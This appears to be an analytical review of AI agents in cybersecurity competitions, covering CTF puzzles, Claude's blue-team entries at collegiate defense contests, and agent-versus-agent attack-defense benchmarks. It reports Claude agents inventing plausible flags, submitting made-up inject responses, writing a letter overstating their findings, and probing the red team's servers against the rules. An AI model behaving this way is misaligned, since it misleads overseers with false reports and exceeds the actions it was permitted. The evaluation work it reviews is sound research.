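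Knowledge like this also helps agents with some challenges that people find extremely hard. Macaulay and colleagues say models are unexpectedly strong at attacking web browsers, because researchers have published so much about browser security. Their account of the position in mid-2026 can be simplified as follows:

| Category | Routine for agents | Still resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Known attacks on weak keys and misused ciphers | Problems that need new mathematics |
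| Websites | Common flaws, including chains of several | Flaws in one site's own business rules, and attacks that depend on exact timing |
| Compiled programs | Most memory-corruption flaws, and many browser flaws | The hardest kernel attacks, and obscure targets |

The cryptography row is the least certain. Macaulay and colleagues write that the hardest cryptography challenges are "untouched" and that models can only recombine patterns they have seen. But Include Security heard that in December 2025 agents could solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, one of the hardest contests, without help. Organizers would be unwise to rely on the mathematics remaining too hard for agents.

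Making a program larger or harder to read doesn't help much either, because it adds more work for human players than for the models. Puzzles seem to resist the models better when there is little for them to learn from. Players from Organizers pointed to symmetric ciphers, for which there are few published solutions, and to software whose documentation contradicts its source code. This protection weakens as soon as somebody publishes a solution.

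Agents fail some challenges for reasons unrelated to difficulty. At Insomni'hack, a 2026 contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The remaining three were a file of about eight gigabytes that the organizers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and a challenge that required players to trick the organizers in person. A person might find any of these easier than a cryptography puzzle that an agent solves in a minute.

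Agents also fail differently from people, who usually know when they are stuck. A model may instead make up a plausible flag based on the challenge's theme. Claude did this at PlaidCTF in 2025, and a year later sylvie found such flags to be the most reliable sign of a banned agent. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes agents in 2026 submitting many wrong flags, faster than a person could.

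A plausible wrong idea can set a team back more than an obviously wrong flag. In the 2026 DEF CON qualifier, the Brazilian team worked on a recording from a fictional classroom system in which students answer questions by radio. Its players correctly extracted 68 short tones and looked for student numbers and answers in them. An agent then found that the tones fitted a grid of 32 pitches, which suggested a five-bit code, and the team believed this for a while. When the players ran out of ideas, they had agents try one cipher after another, without success.

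In the solution, each tone stood for one character, and its pitch gave the character's ASCII code. Players had to discard everything except lowercase letters and underscores. There were no student numbers, though the story had led players to expect them, and the agents had searched for a message under the same mistaken assumption.

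## AI teams defending networks against human attackers

In a collegiate defense competition, the red team sees how each blue team reacts and can change its plan at any time over a day or two, whereas a puzzle designer can lay false trails only before play begins. The AI blue teams known so far all ran on Claude. They finished around the middle of the field, and in two cases their networks lacked some of the equipment the students had.

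### What the Western region asks of a blue team

At the Western regional final in March 2025, each blue team ran a fictional company with three networks. One network was in the cloud and two were on physical machines, and one of the physical networks was largely cut off from the internet. A student competitor counted about 39 machines (moonpiedumplings, 2025, *WRCCDC Regionals Writeup*). The student's team had three usable workstations to manage them from, and later five.

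The organizers had written eight of the applications themselves, so nobody could have studied all the software in advance. They built one of these, a satellite control system, in four hours. The red team said afterwards that another server had a flaw that let attackers run commands on it, and that no team found the flaw during the competition.

The organizers kept at least two injects open at almost all times. One was to write scripts to collect disk space and running services from ten machines, and another was to write a disaster recovery plan. A couple of hours later, organizers in costume walked into the rooms and took away a machine that ran several of the company's services. Only four teams recovered, and the red team used the distraction to break into other machines.

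Volunteers also phoned the teams as customers. They gave 40% of their points for answering the phone, 30% for working services and 30% for customer service. Some callers make deliberately strange requests. At the Pacific Rim regional final in 2026, callers asked students to help kill a spider and to get Russian hackers out of the callers' walls, according to Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026).

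### How uptime, injects and break-ins make a score

No account of Claude's entries includes the Western region's scoring weights, but the weights for NECCDL, in the Northeast, show how strength in one part of the score can make up for weakness in another.

Suppose teams can earn 5,000 points for services and 5,000 for injects, and the red team can take away up to 5,000. Team P keeps its services running but has little time for injects. Team Q suffers more outages and break-ins, but it completes most of its injects and recovers some of its lost points with good incident reports.

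| | Team P | Team Q |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 80% working: 4,000 | 55% working: 2,750 |
| Injects | 40% of the points: 2,000 | 80% of the points: 4,000 |
| Break-ins | −1,500 | −2,500 |
| Recovered through incident reports | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 4,500 | 4,750 |

Team Q won because of its incident reports, even though its services were down nearly half the time. NCCDC gives no points for vague reports. It asks for the network addresses involved, a timeline, the access the attackers obtained, the damage and a plan for repairing it.

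Blue teams also get very little feedback. The national rules prohibit running totals during play and allow at most a ranking at the start of each day. A team can answer injects badly for hours without learning that the graders are rejecting its work, whereas in a puzzle contest it would find out immediately.

### Claude's first two entries, in 2025

Claude first played as a blue team on February 8, 2025, in the eight-hour Western qualifier, and finished 10th of 28. Anthropic describes this as a preliminary experiment and says the attackers did not go after Claude as aggressively as they did the human teams, but its researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. These conditions had opposite effects on Claude's performance, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could defend a network under full attack.

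The regional final on March 28 was a harder test, with 16 hours of play over two days. Claude had a better tool this time, which showed it something closer to what a person sees at a terminal. Anthropic also assigned some agents to harden the network, which means closing off weaknesses before anyone uses them, and others to respond to incidents. Claude finished 6th of 9.

Anthropic says the division of roles let Claude keep its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. If so, Claude must have done worse on something else, perhaps the injects or the phone calls. Anthropic doesn't break down the score or say whether Claude took any calls.

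The student, moonpiedumplings, gives a less flattering account, saying that a "half sized environment" run by Claude didn't do too well. This is compatible with sixth place, and the student had no reason to be jealous of it, since by their own account their team lost to every other team.

More importantly, Claude defended a smaller network than the human teams did. Anthropic confirms that Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as the vulnerable security cameras, because it wasn't feasible to reproduce the human teams' setup exactly. According to the organizers' debriefing, the whole event used 300 physical systems and 200 virtual machines. If Claude received only the virtual part, it had about 40% of a full network, which is close to the student's "half". A smaller network gives attackers fewer ways in, which may partly explain why Claude's services held up better.

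The students had some AI help available too. The organizers had left ChatGPT and another AI service, Perplexity, unblocked on the competition network.

### The aquarium and the rumination

Defending a network for two days produced so much text that Claude's agents had to rely on progress summaries, as they had in the puzzle contests. Anthropic says the method generally worked well, but it failed completely on one server in the regional final.

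Whenever anyone logged on to this server, it played an animation of an aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled up Claude's context, so the system automatically summarized that context and passed the summary to a new Claude. The new Claude had no record that it was supposed to be logging on to a server, and it never got in.

A person can stop the fish by pressing Control-C, Anthropic's Lucas told Axios. The student moonpiedumplings faced a similar trick at the same event that was harder to stop. Attackers had set the team's router to play a very long recording of a machine getting hacked whenever someone logged on. The student had to press several key combinations to escape, and the recording came back even after the student deleted the file that seemed to start it. Eventually the student found another way to open a terminal that didn't trigger the recording.

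The student was annoyed but always knew what the login was for. Claude's agents had lost track of its purpose. They might have coped if the harness had cut off long output or stored the current goal separately from the summaries. Both fixes are easy to add once someone has seen the fish trick, but the people who set up an agent before a competition don't know which trick the organizers or attackers will choose.

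Late in the day at the February qualifier, Claude drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped doing its work, without any such trick to prompt it. Anthropic doesn't entirely understand why. It compares the episode to the "identity crisis" Claude had during an experiment in which it ran a small business for about a month, and to the blissful exchanges that two copies of Claude tend to fall into in long conversations with each other.

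The summaries may have made the drift worse. Each new Claude starts from an earlier one's summary, so a digression in one summary can become the subject of the next. Anthropic hasn't reported testing this. Whatever its cause, the drift would be hard to discover in a puzzle contest, where an agent can start afresh on each challenge.

### Fifth of nine in March 2026

Anthropic returned to the Western region in 2026 with a larger system. It entered two AI teams in the qualifier, but their results don't appear to be public. According to Qweary, one of about 30 people on the red team, two Anthropic research fellows fielded a single team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in the regional final on March 27 and 28, and it finished fifth of nine. Qweary doesn't say how much the two fellows helped during play.

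The AI team had the same scored services as the students and received the same injects, but it did not have to defend three pieces of equipment that needed a physical connection:

- a camera
- a thermal printer
- a control panel with lights and sirens, added on the second day, that simulated a hydroelectric plant

These devices gave the students a lot of trouble. One attacker wrote a script that switched every team's lights and sirens on and off at will, except where students had unplugged the panel and accepted losing points. Qweary spent part of the first day on a program to make a team's telephone beep and flash whenever the team's camera detected movement. The AI team did not have to deal with these attacks or the distraction.

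Even so, Claude kept fewer services running and lost more points to the red team than most of the eight student teams did. At least five teams therefore beat it on each measure, so it ranked sixth at best on both. It finished fifth overall, so its score on injects must have lifted it past at least one team.

Qweary believes the AI team submitted more inject responses than all the other teams combined, but the organizers judged over half of them to be nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

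The first part of this is a little hard to believe. All nine teams received the same injects, so if Claude answered each one once, it could have submitted more responses than the other eight teams combined only if those student teams answered fewer than one in eight on average. More likely, the agents submitted several responses to the same inject, the count included other paperwork such as incident reports, or Qweary's impression was wrong. The rejections are easier to believe, because agents also submit made-up flags in puzzle contests.

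### The letter to the red team

On the second day, one inject required each team to print a message on a thermal printer. The AI team didn't have one, so its agents used an ordinary printer to print a letter to the red team. "I do not sleep. I do not take breaks," they wrote. They claimed that Claude had found the server from which the attackers controlled their hidden programs, discovered several backdoors and filed seven incident reports while restoring services and completing five injects.

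Two of the discoveries were less useful than the letter suggested. The address it gave for the attackers' control server was wrong, according to Qweary, and the attackers were using several servers and changing them regularly anyway. One of the backdoors, an account named svc_backup, was real, but Qweary had planted it on all the AI team's machines as a decoy. Qweary wanted the defenders to remove the obvious account, feel safe and overlook the better-hidden access, and thinks this worked.

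A defender who finds one backdoor doesn't know how many are left, unlike a player who finds a puzzle's flag and knows the puzzle is solved. The attackers may have meant that backdoor to be found, and when it disappears they learn that the defender has found it. At the 2025 debriefing, the red team said it "gives more love" to teams that know the attackers are on their systems, so it is probably unwise for defenders to publicize what they find.

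The red team wrote back that the agents had the wrong address, and suggested they look more closely at some of their own services and at files they assumed were theirs. Just after that, another attacker took down the AI team's router. When the router came back, the agents slowly began to restore their services, but then started shutting them down again, apparently to clean out intruders. They corrected this after losing a good deal of time, and many services were very slow to recover.

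The red team's advice had some basis, because the red team did have hidden access to the AI team's machines. But a blue team loses points whenever a service is down, even if it took the service down itself. The agents needed to find out which files the attackers had changed while keeping everything else running. Instead, they acted on their opponents' message and took services down themselves.

Qweary saw this from the attackers' side, though, and could only guess at the agents' reasons. The timing makes the message a plausible cause, but the router had just failed, which could have caused some of the trouble, and about 30 people were attacking the blue teams at the time. Anthropic presumably has the transcripts, which would show whether the agents acted on the message.

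After the exchange, the red team could also message the agents directly. Someone used the chat to tell them to "point the space laser" at another team, and Qweary doesn't report how the agents responded. The national rules forbid blue teams from initiating contact with the red team during play, though regions can vary the rules, and the inject may have made it unclear whether this contact was allowed.

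One attacker also broke into every blue team's router, found the credentials for the teams' Claude accounts and read all their conversations with Claude, including questions about billing. Qweary doesn't say whether this included the AI team's own agents, but a defender that writes out its plans on a compromised network risks having intruders read them.

### Probing the attackers' servers

Sometime after the letter, the AI team's agents began scanning and probing the servers the red team was actually using, which broke the competition's rules. Qweary reported it, and the organizers "had to have a talk" with the AI team.

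The national penalty for offensive action is disqualification, so the Western organizers were either more lenient with their guest or considered a scan too minor to disqualify it. Investigating the source of an attack is a natural next step for a defender, but the competition forbids it because companies generally may not break into other people's machines, even a criminal's. Teams that are unsure whether an action counts as offensive are supposed to ask the organizers first. It isn't known whether the agents disregarded the ban or were never given it in their instructions.

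Qweary is the only source for the letter's aftermath, the shutdowns, the probing and the rejected injects. Anthropic's account of its competitions covers only 2025, and neither the Western organizers nor any student team seems to have described the AI team's 2026 play publicly. Qweary was there throughout and wrote within days of the event, but was also promoting a rival group of Claude agents built for attacking. That gave Qweary a reason to tell the embarrassing parts of the story, but those parts are specific, and Anthropic and the organizers could easily correct any errors.

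### Persistence and recovery at the national final

The national final took place online on April 24 and 25, 2026. According to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), Claude's agents played as Team 11 against ten student teams and finished seventh. The Star also reported a seventh-place finish. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) reports only ten teams and doesn't mention Claude, which is consistent with the rule that exhibition teams are not ranked.

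Claude's seventh place out of eleven is a better result than it may appear, because all ten student teams had come through regional finals. Claude must have outscored four of the seven student teams that finished behind third-placed Western Washington University, which lists them as Stanford, Central Florida, DePaul, Colorado Boulder, Texas at San Antonio, Massachusetts Lowell and California Irvine.

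The conditions were probably also more equal than in the Western region. Because the final was online, the organizers had little reason to excuse a team from dealing with cameras and printers. They also assigned two to four attackers to each student team instead of letting every attacker target every team. If they did the same for the AI team, it had attackers working against it full time, unlike in the 2025 qualifier.

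Nobody has described how Claude defended its network at the national final. The account of Qweary's attack on the student team that finished sixth, just ahead of Claude, shows what a blue team has to withstand at this level.

Within 15 minutes of the start, Qweary controlled the student team's Windows network and had forged a credential that worked throughout it. The students' countermeasures forced Qweary to forge a new one three times on the first day, after which it switched to other ways in. Defenders have to reset the key behind such a credential twice to cancel it permanently. The students never completed the second reset, and the credential still worked when Qweary tried it again on the second day.

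Attackers call this *persistence*, which means keeping a way back into a system after the defenders have cleaned it. A repair can therefore look successful for a whole day and still be incomplete. Qweary also left backdoors on eight Linux machines, and some of these backdoors rebuilt themselves or restarted the machine when removed. The students found none of them before the end.

The students were much better at recovery. The attackers took down the students' name service, which a network relies on to find its machines, and the students restored it in about an hour. The attackers took it down again, then found and took down the students' backup, but the students recovered each time. They lost the service for good only in the final hours. They finished with fewer than 1,000 points for services, while their attackers collected more than 2,500 for successful break-ins. Qweary still considered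 them the best opponents of the year.

They were also the first to find malware that the red team had hidden on every team's network to set off later, and they removed it in time. When the red team activated it, theirs was the only team whose services stayed up. Claude's services presumably went down along with those of the other nine student teams. Some of those teams later found and removed the malware, but Qweary doesn't say whether Claude's agents did.

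## Language-model agents in attack-defense play

No autonomous system seems to have played human teams in a full attack-defense competition since Mayhem did so in 2016. The rules barred Claude's blue teams from attacking, and agents in puzzle competitions don't have to defend against opponents. The closest anyone has come is a few dozen short matches between agents.

### Entrants since 2016

The DEF CON organizers' records show no successor to Mayhem. Of the 24 teams in the 2018 final, the top ten were all human, according to Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018*. Order of the Overflow also listed the 16 finalists of 2021, all of which had qualified through earlier contests, and none is known to have been a machine. LegitBS had advertised the 2016 machine a year ahead, and later organizers would very likely have publicized one too. A match at a smaller contest, or at China's Robot Hacking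 Games for automated systems, is harder to rule out.

One reason may be that the people best able to build such a machine would rather compete themselves. Theori, a security company, came third in DARPA's 2025 contest for machines, where the systems found and repaired flaws but did not attack each other or face human opponents. DARPA credits Theori with eight wins in DEF CON finals, all as part of human teams.

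### Fifteen-minute matches between Claude agents

In October 2025, Francesco Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published the results of 23 matches on Battlegrounds, a Hack The Box platform. In each match, two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend. The defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's network address.

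A flag that an ordinary user of the machine could read was worth 100 points, and one that required full control was worth 200. A team could earn another 200 points by keeping its services available. A team lost no points when its opponent captured a flag, so a team that did nothing would score 200 unless its opponent disrupted its services.

In the most successful attack, the agent found that the rival's file server let anyone log in. It downloaded a saved command history containing a database password that also opened an ordinary user account, where it read the first flag. It then searched for programs that run with administrator rights, found the Python interpreter among them, and used it to read the second flag.

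The best defensive work was similarly practical. One agent noticed that a reporting program was running in debugging mode and accepted connections from the network, which would have let a visitor run commands on the machine. The agent saved a copy of the startup script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service, which fixed the flaw without breaking the report.

Most teams did less well. Counting both sides of every match gives 46 results:

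| What the team achieved | Teams | Rate | p-value against the break-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
| Patched a flaw and kept its services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.8127 |
| Did both, and the rival never got in | 7 | 15.2% | 0.2057 |

Each p-value comes from Fisher's exact test and is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two true rates were equal. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the agents were better at patching than at breaking in. The odds of a break-in (13 to 33) were about a third of the odds of a patch (25 to 21). The difference was no longer significant when a successful defense also had to leave the services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw,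 such as those for remote logins, and their teams lost availability points as a result.

The 46 results are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that attack and defense were close to parity under the stricter definitions. For the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defense to a 29.7-point advantage for attack, so the data are also compatible with a large advantage for attackers.

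The evidence that agents patch better than they break in is also weaker than its p-value suggests. The match table lists 19 machines, four of which were used twice. In the four repeat matches, seven of the eight teams patched something and none broke in. In the first match on each machine, 47% of teams patched something and 34% broke in. That gap is half the size of the gap across all matches and well short of statistical significance.

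It is also unclear how much the patches helped. Rivals broke into four of the 11 teams that patched a flaw and kept everything running, and into nine of the other 35. Some of the four break-ins on patched teams may have come before the patch, but these figures don't show that patching kept attackers out.

Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, nine of them at 200 points each with no flags taken. The researchers attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those both teams captured a flag of equal value and the one with better availability won, so flags decided only one match. A team could score 200 points by doing nothing. Only five of the 46 teams scored more than that, and 17 scored less. In one match, a team that found and patched a flaw lost 171 to 200 to a team that had done neither.

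People also steered some of the agents. When an attacking agent had trouble with a standard tool for controlling a remote machine, a researcher suggested another method, but the agent did not always adopt it. Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds on June 25, 2025, so the agents tested predate the closure. The 23 matches cost $194 in model fees.

### Twenty-minute matches between different models

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) pitted different models against each other in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and one of the models was the company's alias1. All the models used CAI's harness, and each team again had one attacking and one defending agent.

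The matches lasted 20 minutes, with an availability check every minute. A team earned 13 points for each round in which its service worked, so perfect uptime was worth about 260 points. Flags were worth the same as on Battlegrounds, and a team lost points if its service failed or it damaged a flag. Alias1 played each opponent once on each of ten machines:

| Opponent of alias1 | Wins for alias1 | Ties | Losses |
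|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

These results are not enough to rank the models. If alias1 and GPT-5 were equally good, six decided matches would split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time. Successful attacks were rare, and services often went down or gave wrong answers.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report success rates of 20–40% in the matches and contrast them with scores of 70–89% on tests of security knowledge. The 20–40% figures are shares of matches won, and two flawless agents would tie every match and have a win rate of zero. Low win rates are therefore poor evidence that attack-defense play is hard for the models. The rare attacks and frequent outages are better evidence.

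The company also tested CAI against four other coding agents on the two easiest machines and advertises a score 2.6 times that of the next-best agent. That figure combines CAI's best scores from four matchups, while each rival had only one matchup.

In later matches the company added a planning step. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns an agent's notes into an *attack graph*, a map of the steps that lead from outside a system to its valuable parts. An algorithm then calculates how a defender should divide its effort among those steps, assuming the attacker also chooses well. In the paper's example, putting about two-thirds of the effort into one point and a third into another limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%. The program rewrites this result as advice and adds it to the agent's instructions. A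 team whose two agents shared one graph beat unguided agents by 2 to 1, and beat teams whose agents each had their own graph by 3.7 to 1.

No human team took part in any of these matches, so they don't show how an agent would place against people. The 28% break-in rate depends on the defender as well as the attacker, and both were the same model. The short format could also make agents look stronger than they are. Few people could inspect an unfamiliar machine, repair it and break into its twin in 15 minutes, so an agent might beat good players at that pace and still lose to them over a weekend. At DEF CON, an agent would also face about a dozen teams at once (SRLabs counted 12 in 2025) and programs written to be difficult for experts. It would have to study its rivals' attacks in recorded traffic and keep track of what it was doing for three days. Claude's agents struggled to keep track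 of what they were doing in the collegiate competitions.

### Should attack-defense play replace puzzle competitions?

In December 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues proposed judging both people and machines by attack-defense play and keeping puzzle competitions only as archives and as routine tests for AI systems. They pointed to CAI's puzzle results and argued that, because a puzzle has a fixed answer and never reacts to the player, an entrant can do well by running many copies of an agent day and night. The result therefore measures speed and computing power more than insight into security. In attack-defense play, they said, opponents adapt and a team has to repair its services without interrupting them.

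Alias Robotics stands to gain from both parts of this argument. If puzzles are solved, its agent is one of those that solved them. The paper also advertises the low running costs of alias1, which the company sells by subscription. If attack-defense play becomes the standard, the company already has a benchmark for it, with ten machines it wrote. The argument could be right, but most of the evidence comes from the company's own papers.

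The first half has gained support since December. In CAIBench, the best model solved 46% of Cybench, a public set of professional-level puzzles. Shapira reports that Muse Spark 1.1, a 2026 Meta model, solved 92.9% of the set with one attempt at each puzzle, though with a much larger computing budget. UMassCTF, a university competition, added an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 because agents were solving the easy and medium challenges and spoiling the contest for people who wanted to learn.

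But a high score on published puzzles can partly reflect published solutions. Shapira also cites CTFusion, a system for testing agents in live competitions, where the solve rate was 14.4% on older puzzles and 6.3% on fresh ones. The best human team still led Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, according to Help Net Security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede a "last 5% problem", meaning challenges that need cultural knowledge, hide their dependencies or deliberately frustrate automated analysis. They write that the last 1,000 points at the Dragos contest took another 24 hours, but human teams earned those points. "Solved" is a fair description of many easy and medium contests in 2026, but not of the hardest ones.

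The second half of the argument, that attack-defense play is the better test, has clear support. A puzzle contest has a maximum score, and sixteen teams reached it at BSidesSF in 2026. In attack-defense play, each improvement by one team makes the game harder for the others, so it should still be possible to tell the best teams apart. The format also tests whether an entrant can repair a program without breaking it, the skill on which the Claude agents did worst on Battlegrounds.

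Yet the same matches show that weak entrants can make the format uninformative. More than half ended in draws, and the amount of damage each team had done to its own services decided nearly all the others. The format also requires more equipment, which can go wrong, as happened with Mayhem's reversed traffic feed.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the abilities tested by attack-defense play "remain uniquely human, for now". They had no human results in that format to support this, since all five of CAI's contests were puzzle competitions. Within months the company said its agents with game-theory guidance reasoned better than humans in adversarial situations, but the attack-defense matches it cited were again between agents. Nobody has yet tested either claim by entering such an agent in an attack-defense contest with human teams.

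Organizers have mostly kept the puzzle format and changed the rules or the challenges instead. LakeCTF banned language models. iCTF was an attack-defense competition for many years but has used the puzzle format since its relaunch in 2023, according to Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*. That switch came too early to be a response to capable agents. In March 2026, iCTF added "agentic" challenges, which concern the security of AI agents and their growing role in the field. They made up 16 of the 39 challenges in the high-school division, according to the ACTION Institute (2026).

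### The DEF CON final of August 2026

The DEF CON final is still an attack-defense competition. In 2026 new organizers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, wrote the programs that teams attacked and defended. The group has more than 30 members, all students and alumni of the University of British Columbia and Carnegie Mellon, and UBC (2026) reports that it will run the contest for four years. It had won the previous four finals as the Maple Mallard Magistrates, an alliance that included PPP, the winner in 2016.

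Official play lasted about seven hours on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third, and teams could keep working overnight. The challenges included protecting Netscape Navigator, a web browser from 1994, and working with a computer architecture invented for the event. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, gives the leading scores:

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
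| 1 | Blue Water | 578,103 |
| 2 | 0x4b52 | 454,797 |
| 3 | SuperDiceCodeLovers | 425,686 |

Blue Water, which combined members of six teams, won with a score 27% higher than the runner-up's. It had come second in each of the previous three years.

A new rule, the "rebate", let teams recover some of the points they lost for a stolen flag if they found that flag in their recorded network traffic and submitted it. If a rival's attack made a team's service send back the flag, the flag passed through the team's network and appeared in the recording. The team could then claim the rebate even if it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw.

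Finding a stolen flag in network traffic is easy when it appears as plain text, because a program can search for anything shaped like a flag. If the attacker scrambles the flag before sending it out, the search is much harder, and the victim may have to work out the whole attack to read it. One challenge involved smuggling data out as patterns from the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that live or die on a grid. Kevin Stevens, a doctoral student on Blue Water, built and ran a service to handle the rebates. Much of this work is repetitive enough to automate, though good judgment by whoever wrote the search would help with disguised flags.

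It is hard to establish how much AI the finalists used. In the 2025 final, Blue Water player Sampriti didn't know the team's agent had finished a challenge until a judge announced that the team had already won it. DEF CON told the story when it introduced the new organizers in 2026, and wrote that it expected "that novelty to be the norm" that year. Georgia Tech says the tool completed the challenge in record time. The judge's announcement suggests that the challenge was a race to solve one problem, not an attack on a rival's service, so the agent may not have done any attack-defense work.

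DEF CON was only stating an expectation. The organizers had a rule on AI for the May qualifier but don't seem to have published one for the final. Georgia Tech's account of Blue Water's victory doesn't mention AI, and no finalist appears to have described its use of agents that weekend. Given what happened in 2025 and how much agents had improved since, the leading teams probably used them.

At the same conference, AI Village ran *HalCTF*, a separate event for agents competing without human help. Teams of up to five people each entered an agent, which had a fixed period to break into the organizers' challenges and submit the flags.

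## Teams that combine people and machines

Shellphish, which built Mechanical Phish, was the only team to qualify for both the machine-only final and the human final at DEF CON in August 2016. In the human final, its machine worked alongside its players, and the team finished tenth of fifteen.

According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Mechanical Phish observed the players as they typed commands into a program to look for flaws, and used these sessions as starting points for its own search. Starting points matter a great deal to a fuzzer. Without human help, Mechanical Phish started with just the word "fuzz", according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by members of the team.

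Suppose a program plays a game, and its flaw is in the code that stores the winner's name. A fuzzer, which makes random changes to the program's input, will almost never win the game. Symbolic execution can solve for a single condition, but winning takes a series of good moves. A person can win in a minute without noticing the flaw. The fuzzer can then replay the winning moves and lengthen the name until the program crashes.

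Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that Mechanical Phish found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities by building on human input. They don't say how many vulnerabilities the team found or how many became working attacks, so readers can't work out how many points Mechanical Phish's share was worth.

### Alex Rebert's problem

On ForAllSecure's podcast, the host took Shellphish's tenth place as a sign that mixed teams might not make a big difference. Alex Rebert, Mayhem's team captain, replied that such results are hard to interpret, because a mixed team's success could come from the people or from the system. A mediocre result is equally hard to interpret, since Shellphish's players might have finished tenth or fourteenth without the machine. Even Mayhem's entry was slightly mixed, because Rebert repaired the system overnight.

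Better records would only partly solve this problem. Suppose a team's players would solve 6 challenges alone, its system would solve 3 alone, and together they solve 11. Working separately, they would solve at most 9 different challenges, so at least 2 of the 11 needed both the players and the system. Any division of the credit for those is arbitrary.

The final standings show only the 11, but the team could still use the 5 to judge whether the system was worth running and the 8 to judge whether the players were still needed.

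### The same machine with and without helpers

After DEF CON, members of Shellphish measured how much people could help their machine, Mechanical Phish, find bugs. They selected 85 programs written for DARPA's contest that a person could use by typing text. The machine found 36 bugs in them on its own and 56 with help from people who were not security experts, an increase of 55%. They recruited many of the helpers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

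The helpers' goal was to make a program do something new, not to find bugs. The system showed them a short description of the program, records of earlier sessions and a list of messages that the program could print but hadn't yet. In a game, for example, they could try to make an unseen "YOU WIN!!!" appear. The system then altered their inputs in search of crashes.

This experiment supports Shellphish's account of how its players helped Mechanical Phish at DEF CON. It doesn't measure how much they helped, because the programs were chosen to suit people, there were no opponents, and the researchers counted bugs instead of successful attacks. It also doesn't show how much the machine helped the players, which a team would want to know before deciding whether to bring one.

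### How students shared work with an AI assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour puzzle competition on a university campus, with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study, and 17 of those had never played in such a competition. The researchers gave the participants CTFriend, a chat assistant running on Claude models, and collected 2,299 messages from the 38 who used it.

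Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine solutions with it. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

Many players ended up relaying commands and output between the AI and their computer. After the assistant suggested a command, players took a median of 23 seconds to send back the output. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands, although most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it.

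Lower-scoring teams handed the AI larger tasks as the competition went on, while higher-scoring teams gave it whole challenges early and then broke the remaining ones into smaller parts. The higher-scoring teams also told the AI what they had noticed, for instance that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for those with less. This suggests the person's skill still mattered a lot. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges players said they had already solved with AI, so this measure partly reflects practice at solving challenges.

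### The same challenges without people

The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best combination, a company's proprietary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 out of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. The model fees were $96.32 according to the paper's introduction, or $95.32 according to its results section.

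| Entrant | Challenges solved | Points | Place among the human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4,900 | 2nd |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4,600 | 3rd, level with one team |
| Proprietary agent, Opus 4.1 | 10 | 4,300 | 5th |

The best agent reached its score in about four hours of running time. But the average times in the paper add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17 challenges, so the four hours probably exclude most of the time it spent on challenges it didn't solve. Agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the proprietary agent's developers ran it at the researchers' request. Its second place therefore comes from comparing scores, not from competing live.

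The students had access to the same models, yet most of their teams scored lower than the best agents. The researchers blame vague prompts and missing context, which probably explain part of the gap, but the tools also differed. The best agents could run commands, install software and retry for hours, while the students typically copied commands and output back and forth. Giving the students the same agents would be a fairer test of what people add.

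The proprietary agent's developers did something close to this afterwards. They gave it hints on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them. That raised its score to 5,700 points, enough for first place.

One of the two was a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when given the right password. The agent's machine had no display, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run the program. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the code. The agent then found the thousands of random numbers it had to reproduce to recover the flag.

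These hints look useful, but the developers don't seem to have given the agent the same extra time without them, and it might have solved one of the two challenges on another attempt anyway. Supplying the password list was also more like fixing the agent's environment than solving the challenge.

### Different tasks are hard for people and agents

People and agents often failed at different challenges in this competition, so a mixed team could solve additional challenges as well as gain speed. Agents did best when they could read a file, write a program and run it, as in most cryptography challenges. On one such challenge, 75% of the agents succeeded, compared with about 51% of the human teams. Agents had more trouble when they had to use several tools in sequence or keep track of a changing website.

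The sizes of these differences are less reliable than their direction. The paper reports the same 10.47 percentage point gap for cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering. It also reports that agents were 55.62 points ahead of people on miscellaneous challenges, which can't be right because no agent solved more than 40% of them.
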